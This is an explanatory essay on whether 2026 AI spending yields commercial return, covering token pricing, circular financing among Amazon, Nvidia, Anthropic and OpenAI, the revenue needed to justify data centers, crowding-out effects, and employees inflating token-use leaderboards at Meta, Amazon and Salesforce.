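# AI capability and commercial return: how to tell productive AI spending from compute spent for its own sake

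## What the dispute is about

Companies spend on artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. A few very large ones build data centers and fill them with the specialized chips that run AI models. Many more pay to use the models, for example to write software. Both kinds of spending grew very fast in 2026, and by mid-year investors, economists and some of the companies paying to use the models were asking who gains from it.

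In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expected to invest as much as $828 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Revenue from AI models is much smaller. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a revenue run rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). In late November, Parekh put the run rate of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $70 billion (2026, newsletter post *AI*). A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so a fast-growing company has received far less than its run rate suggests. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

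The gap between the two totals indicates how much revenue the builders are counting on later, but it is not a loss. The $828 billion buys equipment that will work for several years, the five companies have AI income of their own, and part of what customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI goes on to the owners of data centers. In the third quarter, four of the five companies spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

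### The charge and the defense

Critics argue that much of this money benefits few besides the vendors, the companies that sell AI models, AI chips or the cloud services that run them. A critic can accept that AI is useful, for example that a model writes working code, and still ask what the buyer had gained from it by the end of the year.

Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*. A top executive said the cost was getting harder to justify, and the company saw no clear link between its use of tokens (the small pieces of text by which vendors meter AI use) and better features for its customers. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found savings well below projections, although most planned to spend more. Some employers had ranked their staff by token use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's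 chief executive, conceded that critics' fairest question is whether the money will ever come back as revenue.

Uber is only one company, and savings can be real even when they fall short of a projection. The more damaging problem is that buyers often cannot say what they got for their money. DePillis's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* quotes Howard Rubin, an economist who advises companies on technology budgets, who said that firms treat AI as an investment, "but it's a risky investment in case it has no return."

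Defenders answer that the gains are real but arrive late and escape the usual measures. In August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put worldwide spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at almost $10 billion a month, and customers who got nothing for their money would presumably stop paying. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin told Thompson (2026), in *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, that the AI agents behind the large bills were only five months old in May. He said that firms with any new technology swing between spending too little and too much before they find a balance between labor and machines. Axios points out that most of the economy has barely started with AI.

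Both camps can accept all of these facts, because a company in the middle of a costly trial looks much like one wasting its money. The defense of the spending has a weakness, though, because delay and poor measurement can excuse any result. Evidence could refute it only once its supporters specify when returns should appear and how to measure them. Equally, going over budget in the first year is little evidence about the spending that remains after the next budget review.

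### What the buyer pays for

An AI developer uses compute, the processing done by AI chips, at two stages. In training, the chips adjust the numbers inside a model until it handles text well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. A training run costs the same however many customers use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every request. Vendors usually recover the inference cost by charging for tokens, each a few characters of English.

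A chatbot takes one question and gives one answer, while an agent repeatedly plans, uses a tool such as a file search, and adds the result to its working text. The model has to process the whole text again each round, so token use grows as the text gets longer. Thompson cites an estimate from O'Laughlin's firm, SemiAnalysis, that a typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before any answer appears.

Vendors charge different rates for different tokens, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* explains. Text a model writes costs the most. Text it reads for the first time costs less, and text it has already processed costs the least, because the vendor can store ("cache") the earlier work and reuse it.

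*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives the figures for a real case. An agent running on GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, attempted 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. The average attempt cost about 32 cents:

| | Tokens per task | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $2.50 | $0.05 |
| Cached input | 49,000 | $0.25 | $0.01 |
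| Output | 17,000 | $15.00 | $0.26 |

Output made up a fifth of the tokens and four fifths of the cost. The imbalance was much greater in the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), where output was under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost with the model on its low-effort setting.

All 80 attempts cost $25.72, and the agent solved 36 tasks, so each solved task cost 71 cents, failures included. The score of 36 out of 80 measures capability, which is how hard a task a model can do reliably. It doesn't measure commercial return, which is the extra income or saved cost that spending brings, less the spending itself. No benchmark score does. Paying 71 cents is well worth it if a solved task saves an engineer an hour, but the money is wasted if nobody needed the task done. If an engineer has to check all 80 results to find the 36 good ones, the engineer's time may cost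 more than the tokens.

### When capability and return compete

People who say that AI capability competes with commercial return may mean any of three tradeoffs, and settling one does not settle the others. An AI developer must divide its chips between researching its next model and serving current customers. A customer must choose between a stronger model and a cheaper one. Across an economy, the credit, electricity and construction labor used for data centers are not available for housing or factories.

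In each case, the tradeoff is real when the budget is limited, whether in dollars, chips or electricity, and moving a dollar toward capability lowers the return earned elsewhere. Spending a dollar that would otherwise have sat idle does not lower that return.

Take the customer first. Suppose a solved task is worth $5, and the GPT-5.4 agent solves 45 in every 100, as it did above. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a stronger and more recent model, the same numbers of tokens would cost about 85 cents an attempt. Suppose that it solves 70. For 100 tasks:

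- Cheaper model: 45 × $5 − 100 × $0.32 = $193
- Stronger model: 70 × $5 − 100 × $0.85 = $265

The stronger model here costs more than two and a half times as much as the cheaper one, but it still gives a higher return when a solved task is worth more than about $2.12. Below that value, the cheaper model gives the higher return.

If the same customer instead has thousands of such tasks and a fixed budget of $85, the stronger model still yields $265. The cheaper one can make about 266 attempts for the same money, solve about 120 tasks and yield roughly $510. The customer now faces a tradeoff because the budget is the limit, and each attempt with the stronger model displaces more than two with the cheaper one.

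Some American businesses seem to be in that position, or to believe they are. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. The share of use going to frontier models, the most capable on the market, fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The figures do not show whether firms gained or lost by switching.

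For AI developers, You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. Research can therefore raise the return over a year or two. In any given week, however, the supply of chips is fixed, and Thompson recalls that demand for agents strained Anthropic's servers. It is uncertain how much of the revenue growth this loop explains. You and Bye suggest that sales took off when coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, but they distinguish revenue due to better models from revenue due to more people adopting AI. Only revenue due to better models is evidence that capability pays for itself.

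The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that spending on data centers is reducing investment in the rest of the economy. When nearly everyone has a job and lenders have little credit to spare, heavy borrowing by one industry raises interest rates, so other businesses invest less. He argues that data centers also take scarce electricity and drive up the price of memory chips. The effect depends on the state of the economy, because extra spending can encourage other investment when unemployment is high. Technology booms also do not always crowd out other investment. Non-technology investment in the United States rose during the 1990s boom, which Krugman attributes mostly to money flowing in from abroad.

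Economists at Goldman Sachs reached a milder conclusion two months earlier. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that they put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or about 2% of US output. They estimated that borrowing to fund it had raised companies' interest costs by only 0.05 percentage points and had perhaps reduced other investment by $10 billion. They also found that data centers were drawing builders away from other projects because data centers offer profit margins more than twice as high.

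The two accounts disagree about interest rates. Krugman calls the AI boom the main cause of soaring long-term rates. His main evidence is a chart in which technology investment rises as a share of the economy after the start of 2023 while all other investment falls. The chart would look the same if something other than AI had caused that fall. The Goldman estimate tries to isolate the effect of AI borrowing, but its $10 billion figure leaves out the effects of AI's demand for construction workers and electricity. A tradeoff in construction labor looks well established, but its total cost to the rest of the economy still seems uncertain.

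### Definitions that a test can contradict

AI spending is productive if it yields more value to someone outside the AI industry than it costs. Testing a claim that some spending is productive requires identifying the person or company outside the industry, establishing what changed for them, and comparing that change with the full cost. It also requires estimating what would have happened without the AI or with a different model. For example, a team that would have finished the same work on time anyway gained nothing from the tokens it used.

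Compute spent for its own sake is AI use that would continue even if nothing improved except the usage figure. A company can test for this by choosing a result in advance, such as the share of customer complaints it resolves within a day, and tracking it for two quarters while token use rises. If the result does not improve, cutting back would show that the spending was a failed experiment, while carrying on would show that the company was buying usage. A company that never chose a result cannot rule out that it is buying usage.

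A failed experiment is unproductive, but it is not compute spent for its own sake. Without this distinction, critics will find serious waste in the early years of any technology, and defenders can call any spending an experiment, even if nobody intended to check what it achieved.

Total figures can also hide waste inside a program that pays for itself. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI and saves $3 million, but the last $200,000 of that spending saved only $50,000. The average return is $2 on every dollar spent. The marginal return, the return on the last dollar spent, is a loss of 75 cents, and the firm would be $150,000 better off without the last $200,000 of spending. People who defend the program by its average return and people who criticize it by its marginal return can both be right, but a decision to expand or cut the budget depends on the marginal return.

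The form of the contract affects that margin. Elisity, a cybersecurity company that DePillis describes, pays a flat fee for 150 users and says its bill would quadruple if the vendor charged by the token. Under a flat fee, one more request costs the customer nothing, so employees have reason to make requests of almost no value, but the vendor still pays for the inference. A use that looks worthwhile at the flat fee may therefore be worth less than the inference costs.

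A buyer's private return can differ from the benefit to everyone. Parekh notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. If a free user saves an hour, the gain doesn't appear in any vendor's revenue or any company's accounts, so revenue understates the benefit of AI to people outside the industry. Other effects make private returns overstate the wider benefit. Makers of cars and personal computers pay more for memory chips because data centers need so many. Krugman adds that the US tax code in effect subsidizes the building boom, so an investor can profit from a project that costs the country more than it yields. A company may also earn its return by taking customers from a rival, which adds little to the total benefit.

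### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge AI spending can start with the money and finish with the decision to stop:

1. Trace AI revenue to buyers outside the industry, since in circular deals a vendor funds its own customer.
2. Check what token counts measure.
3. Follow software from written code to actual use.
4. Count the full cost of extra output, including the time people spend checking it.
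5. Decide how capable a model to pay for.
6. Examine how AI developers divide compute between research and customers.
7. Look for gains in company accounts and national statistics.
8. Measure the return in factories.
9. Work out what a robot's useful hour costs.
10. Set a budget, and decide beforehand which result would end the spending.

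## Tracing AI revenue to buyers outside the industry

Suppose a dental practice pays $100 a month for software that writes up patient notes with AI. The application company that sells it has no model of its own, so it buys tokens from an AI developer such as Anthropic. The AI developer rents chips from a cloud company such as Microsoft, which bought them from a chip maker such as Nvidia. All four sellers report revenue, but the dental practice is the only buyer outside the AI industry.

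The table shows how the $100 might divide. The AI developer passes on 58% of its revenue, which was Anthropic's actual ratio of compute and infrastructure costs to revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts those costs at about $9.9 billion, on revenue of $17 billion. The other amounts are illustrative.

| Company | Revenue | Pays to the next company | Keeps |
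|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| AI developer | $50 | $29 | $21 |
| Cloud company | $29 | $15 | $14 |
| Chip maker | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $194 | $94 | $100 |

The four revenues add up to $194, although the dental practice paid only $100. The other $94 is the same money counted again as it changes hands. An analyst can avoid this double counting by adding up either what end customers paid or what each company keeps after paying the next one. Adding Amazon's cloud revenue to Anthropic's revenue and calling the total "AI revenue" also double counts, because some of Amazon's revenue came from Anthropic.

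The chip maker has the smallest revenue in the table but by far the largest in the real accounts. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about four times what Anthropic and OpenAI together received from their customers in the third quarter. The difference is investment, which Nvidia's customers fund with profits from other businesses, borrowing or money from shareholders. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the sales went to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. Some of those chips run the hyperscalers' own products, such as web search, so not all of the investment depends on AI developers finding customers.

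Tracing an AI developer's revenue to its source is harder than the table suggests. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. That group can include a hospital and an AI start-up that pays its token bill with venture capital. The hospital's money comes from outside the industry, but the start-up's comes from investors until it has paying customers.

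Conversely, revenue that appears to come from inside the AI industry can originate with buyers outside it. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its "largest revenue counterparties". Amazon offers Claude through its cloud service, AWS, where more than 100,000 customers use it, so money Anthropic receives from Amazon may have come from an insurer or a retailer.

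### When a supplier funds its own customer

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Amazon's deal with Anthropic is one of the best-documented examples. In 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, according to Anthropic. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

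The accounting makes such deals look better than an ordinary sale at a discount. Amazon records its $5 billion as an asset, not a cost, because it now owns more of Anthropic. If Anthropic spends the same $5 billion on AWS, Amazon records it as revenue. Amazon can also book a profit when Anthropic's shares rise in value, even though no customer has paid it that money. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, mainly from those shares.

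Amazon's new investment of at most $25 billion would cover no more than a quarter of Anthropic's pledge, which limits how much of the deal can be circular. The rest of the pledge has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it more than it spent on compute. By Kahn's figures, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that period and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. So far, then, Anthropic has mostly saved Amazon's investment and has not needed that money to pay for its purchases from Amazon.

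OpenAI is closer to what critics have in mind. According to Built In, Microsoft invested $13 billion in the company, which spent most of it on Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's revenue from customers does not yet cover its costs, so investors' money pays for part of its compute.

Even then, the revenue is real in the sense that the supplier delivered something and received cash for it. Companies in many industries finance their customers (Fortune, 2025), and a supplier can have good reasons to do it. Activant Capital, an investment firm, argues that Nvidia funds small cloud companies to create competition among its buyers. A chip maker that sold only to a few giants would struggle to keep its gross margin above 70%. TechSpot's *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* quotes a leaked memo in which Nvidia denied relying on such arrangements to increase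 its revenue.

The size of Nvidia's best-known deal supports the company's position. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a figure many articles still repeat. *The Great AI Circular Financing Loop* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that the investment came to $30 billion and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said $100 billion was "not in the cards." Thirty billion dollars is about a quarter of Nvidia's current quarterly sales.

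Guarantees are more worrying than investments because an investor can lose only what it put in, while a guarantor has to take over the customer's debts if the customer defaults. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio. The Financial Times' *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* (2026) puts Nvidia's cash from operations at about $200 billion a year and concludes that it could survive the failure of one or two customers. The Ohio guarantee would exceed a year of that cash.

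Whether a deal is sensible or wasteful depends on facts that a careful reader can often find in company accounts. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, looks at how few customers a supplier depends on, how much debt is secured by chips, how quickly owners write the chips down, and whether customers generate cash. Cash from outside customers is probably the best indicator. If a customer could pay its supplier's bills from its own sales, the supplier's investment in it is an ordinary stake in a growing business. But the supplier is paying for its own revenue if the customer would stop buying once the investment stopped. Idle chips would be further evidence of this, since a customer with real demand would use them.

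### Profits at one end, losses at the other

In August 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, applied a similar argument to the whole industry. Slok (2026) found that companies that make chips and equipment had an average profit margin of 41%, while AI developers had a margin of −59%. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the company that sells to the end customer earns the better margin. Slok concluded that investors, not customers, are paying for the chip makers' profits, so those profits depend on AI developers continuing to find financing for their losses.

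The −59% is an average of just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it gives them equal weight. It also rests on estimates from early 2026. The third-quarter accounts allow a better test:

| | Revenue | Operating loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | −135% |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the OpenAI figures from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The simple average of the two margins is −69%, a little worse than Slok's number, but it isn't representative of either company. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its third-quarter loss came mainly from expensive short-term compute, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching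 employees' donations.

OpenAI's loss is less certain than the table suggests. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at $10.9 billion for the same quarter. The higher figure includes stock-based pay, which may explain the difference. OpenAI fits Slok's description on either figure. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than its expected revenue of $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027.

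Slok's argument is right about one large customer but too simple to describe the chip makers' income as a whole. More than half of Nvidia's data center sales went to hyperscalers, which make large profits from advertising, shopping and office software. But most of the biggest spenders now invest more than their operations bring in.

Oracle is the cloud company most exposed to OpenAI, with which it signed a $300 billion contract. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and another $260 billion of lease commitments for projects that haven't begun. In its last financial year, Oracle spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its debt and lease payments.

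Anthropic's accounts show a different risk. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 11 years of revenue at its October run rate. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little notice, so in June it had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver. Even if Anthropic is profitable today, it could be unable to meet its commitments if growth stopped.

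Investors have begun to treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Anthropic still raised more than $100 billion in a public share sale in November, while OpenAI had to give investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round that it had already scaled back. Lower share prices make new capital more expensive, and OpenAI is the AI developer that needs capital most. The fall in prices is not evidence, however, that customers are buying less.

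### JPMorgan's $650 billion

The whole build-out can earn a normal return only if outside customers pay enough for it. JPMorgan estimated in late 2025 that AI providers would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the expected investment. New Left Review's *After AI* converts this into $35 a month from each of 1.5 billion iPhone users, or 0.55% of world output.

According to Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, JPMorgan expected companies to build 122 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The $650 billion estimate matches 10 percent simple interest on $6.5 trillion, a sum within that range. That calculation assumes the data centers never wear out, and it leaves out the cost of electricity and staff.

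Chips wear out, or at least fall behind newer ones. Storm gives servers and networking equipment a useful life of three to five years, and New Left Review puts IT equipment at almost three quarters of the investment. At that share, a $6 trillion build-out would include about $4.5 trillion of equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, recovering its cost with a 10% return takes about $1.19 trillion a year, calculated like the payments on a five-year loan. A 10% return on the other $1.5 trillion adds $150 billion. The total is about $1.34 trillion a year, excluding power, which is twice JPMorgan's figure. If the equipment lasts seven years, the total falls to about $1.07 trillion.

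These estimates are rough, and the requirement could be lower, since owners may not need to spend as much on replacing old chips as they originally paid. Computing power gets cheaper, so $1 trillion of new chips in 2031 will do more work than $1 trillion of chips did in 2026. The result still depends more on the equipment's useful life than on almost anything else, and nobody has yet run a large fleet of current AI chips for seven years.

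Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. Over a full year that would be $108 billion, about a sixth of the $650 billion target. Using quarterly revenue is safer than adding up run rates. Landymore notes that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The $108 billion leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, so the industry as a whole is closer to the target. If those companies' AI income is added, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI paid them has to be subtracted, for the reason shown in the first table.

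Growth could close the gap. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the company forecasts $105 billion for 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled every year, it would pass $650 billion in a little over two and a half years. Anthropic's revenue is still more than doubling each year, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. The revenue needed to close the gap is also rising as planned investment grows. JPMorgan expected data centers to need about $700 billion of funding in 2026, but by October five companies alone planned to invest up to $828 billion.

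### Why construction raises GDP first

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. When a company builds a data center, the construction counts toward GDP as it happens, even if the data center never has a customer. If the owner later writes the building off, GDP does not fall by the amount of the loss. A building boom can therefore raise economic growth for several years while benefiting no one outside the industry except those it pays to build.

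Imported chips reduce the amount that data center spending adds to US GDP. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data center, including $50 million on chips and servers from abroad. The whole $100 million counts as investment, but statisticians then subtract the $50 million of imports because another country produced them, so US GDP rises by $50 million.

This explains much of the disagreement about how much AI contributed to US economic growth in 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that year that the economy, excluding information-processing equipment and software, grew at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same figure for the economy outside the technology sector and attributes 40% of growth in those months to the AI boom. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, later argued that AI investment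 had added little to US growth in 2025 as a whole because so much of the hardware was imported (Tech Newsday, *Analysts push back on claims AI is driving the economy*, 2026).

Furman's category is also much broader than AI, since it includes ordinary office computers and software. Growth without the boom would have been higher than 0.1%, because some of the workers and money would have gone to other uses. Hatzius's estimate is the better guide to what the spending added to American production. Neither estimate measures whether anyone used the data centers productively. That requires evidence on output, which a later section covers.

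### Memory chips, power and credit

The case that data centers take resources from other producers is strongest for memory chips. The market research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. It forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise about 29% in 2026 while shipments of phones and PCs each fall about 14%, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Higher prices and lower sales together suggest a shortage of parts, because a drop in demand for phones alone would probably have lowered prices.

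Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

The evidence on electricity is weaker. Wray cites an estimate that data centers will need 57 gigawatts between 2025 and 2028, about 4% of US generating capacity. That seems manageable nationally, but a new data center draws power from a local grid, where its share can be much larger. A demand forecast also can't show who will go without. That would take local evidence, such as a factory that could not get a connection or households whose bills rose after a data center opened.

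Five hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their yearly average over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America count that Rogelberg cites. In November 2026 the Bank of England said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). This borrowing does not prove that other companies went without loans, and Goldman Sachs estimated only a small effect on those companies' interest costs, as the previous section noted.

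The larger danger may come if the lending stops. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in June that if hyperscalers cut their spending, many of their indebted suppliers could struggle to repay their loans. Such a supplier could fail even if the data centers it helped build were full of paying customers.

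## Checking what token counts measure

Revenue measures how much customers paid for AI, and token counts measure how much they used it, but neither is evidence that the use did any good. In early 2026, several large technology companies treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, and some of their staff responded by using tokens just to raise their counts, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing.

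### How companies came to reward token use

Employers originally rewarded token use to get reluctant employees to try new tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg for *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Tokens were an obvious thing to reward because vendors already count them for billing.

Meta's ranking became the best known. An employee built it without being asked and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used 281 billion. Meta also had a separate official dashboard for engineers and had told staff that "AI-driven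 impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

Amazon had a similar ranking, Kirorank, which scored employees by their activity on Kiro, its AI programming platform. The company also wanted more than 80% of its engineers to use AI every week.

Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that Salesforce expected each engineer to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. A small program on the engineer's screen showed the running total next to the minimum, and a web page let anyone look up a colleague's spending.

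Nvidia's Jensen Huang went much further in March, saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang had an interest in engineers using more of them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. This is weak evidence about other engineers because it describes only one, chosen for being the best.

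### How staff inflated their figures

A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about three ways they had inflated their AI use. They asked the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking up the answers. They also had it build prototypes of features that nobody intended to finish, and gave it jobs that would have been quicker by hand. The engineer was new to the company and did this out of fear of seeming to use too little AI, not to top a ranking.

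At Salesforce, engineers asked AI for whole products unrelated to their work. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which pushes the average up. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon employees used an internal tool called MeshClaw to run agents on pointless tasks. Amazon had said that usage would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching the numbers.

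The cost of these tokens is hard to establish, even at Meta, where the total count is public. Gergely estimates that 60 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, which would make Meta's total $300 million. But agents mostly reread text they have already processed, and in the earlier GPT-5.4 example the vendor charged a tenth of the normal input price for such text. At a tenth of Munis's rate, or 50 cents per million, Meta's total would be $30 million. So a token count isn't enough even to estimate the bill unless it separates the kinds of token.

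Tom's Hardware asks how reliable the demand figures behind data center spending are if some of the use is for show. Meta's figures suggest that such use at one company could not explain much of the demand. In May, Luria told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of more than $70 billion, or about $6 billion a month. All of Meta's use, productive or not, would have been about 15% of that if it cost $900 million, and under 2% if it cost $100 million, which Gergely considers possible after discounts. Use for show at several of the largest customers at once, however, may have exaggerated that spring's growth.

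One Meta engineer suspected that the company had a better reason for the ranking, which was to collect records of employees working with agents as training data for its own coding model. If so, even pointless tasks might have produced useful data. This is one person's guess, and the reason would not apply to a company that doesn't train models.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

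Before there is a target for token use, an engineer uses an agent because a task seems to call for it, so a rising token count means that agents are doing more of the work. Once the employer rewards a high count, the engineer can raise it by finding more useful work for the agent or, much more easily, by leaving it to run on nothing in particular. A manager who sees only the count cannot tell which the engineer did.

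Before token counts, some software companies judged programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. Programmers could meet that standard with repetitive code that a better design would have made unnecessary.

Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, proposes ranking engineers by their output instead. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that tokenmaxxing was "directionally correct" but went too far. Ranking by output is an improvement only if the measure of output is harder to inflate than token counts. An engineer ranked by number of pull requests, for instance, can split one change into three.

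Shopify, an e-commerce company, kept its token figures and avoided most of the trouble. It had celebrated its heaviest users since 2025, but its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also asked them what they were building, so anyone padding their usage would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added an automatic cutoff for sudden jumps in spending. The cutoff caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems.

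### How the schemes ended

Claudeonomics closed two days after the press reported on it. Meta said the employee who built it had decided to close it. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company told engineers it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact." A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people by their contributions, though some employees remembered it differently.

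Amazon closed Kirorank in May, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The company said it had never approved the ranking as a formal tool. By July, workplaces were generally cutting back on tokenmaxxing as the bills arrived, according to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026). Uber, for example, had begun to cap each employee's spending.

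Amazon did not give up on token counts, however. In an October memo to its engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), engineering leaders called such metrics "deeply flawed" but wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter." Their reasons were that the teams that had embraced AI the most were delivering more and that people who were not adopting it were falling behind. The memo has no figures to support this, and Amazon's own employees had been inflating the count that spring. A company where nobody had a reason to inflate the count would provide a fairer test.

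### Tokens and commits at JetBrains

JetBrains, which makes programming tools and has about 2,600 employees, set no target for token use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to compare engineers' AI spending, measured in tokens, with their output, measured in commits (saved changes to a program's code). JetBrains counts tokens whenever an engineer's coding agent calls a model. The data cover 404 engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026.

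The researchers first compared each engineer's weeks with the same engineer's other weeks, so that lasting differences in skill or job could not affect the result. A week with twice the engineer's usual tokens had about 10% more commits. In the fitted relationship, commits grow with tokens raised to the power of 0.13, so a week with ten times the tokens would have about 35% more commits. If commits had grown in proportion to tokens, the power would have been 1.

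Commits are a crude measure of work, since one engineer may save a change in one commit and another in five. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using lines of code to correct for this. The link between tokens and work became stronger but was still far from proportional. The researchers also checked whether commits come later than the tokens used to produce them. Token use and commits were correlated mostly on the same day, and the correlation disappeared after about four working days, so a weekly comparison should capture most of it.

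Next, the researchers sorted the weeks by number of commits and divided them into five equal groups. Within each group, they compared a week of heavy token use (the 90th percentile) with a week of light use (the 10th percentile). The heavy week had 39 to 240 times as many tokens, depending on the group. So a manager who learns that one engineer used 50 times as many tokens as another still can't tell which of them committed more code.

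Differences between individual engineers accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly token use, while role and team did not help predict it. Engineers seem to have settled habits in how much they use agents, regardless of the week's work.

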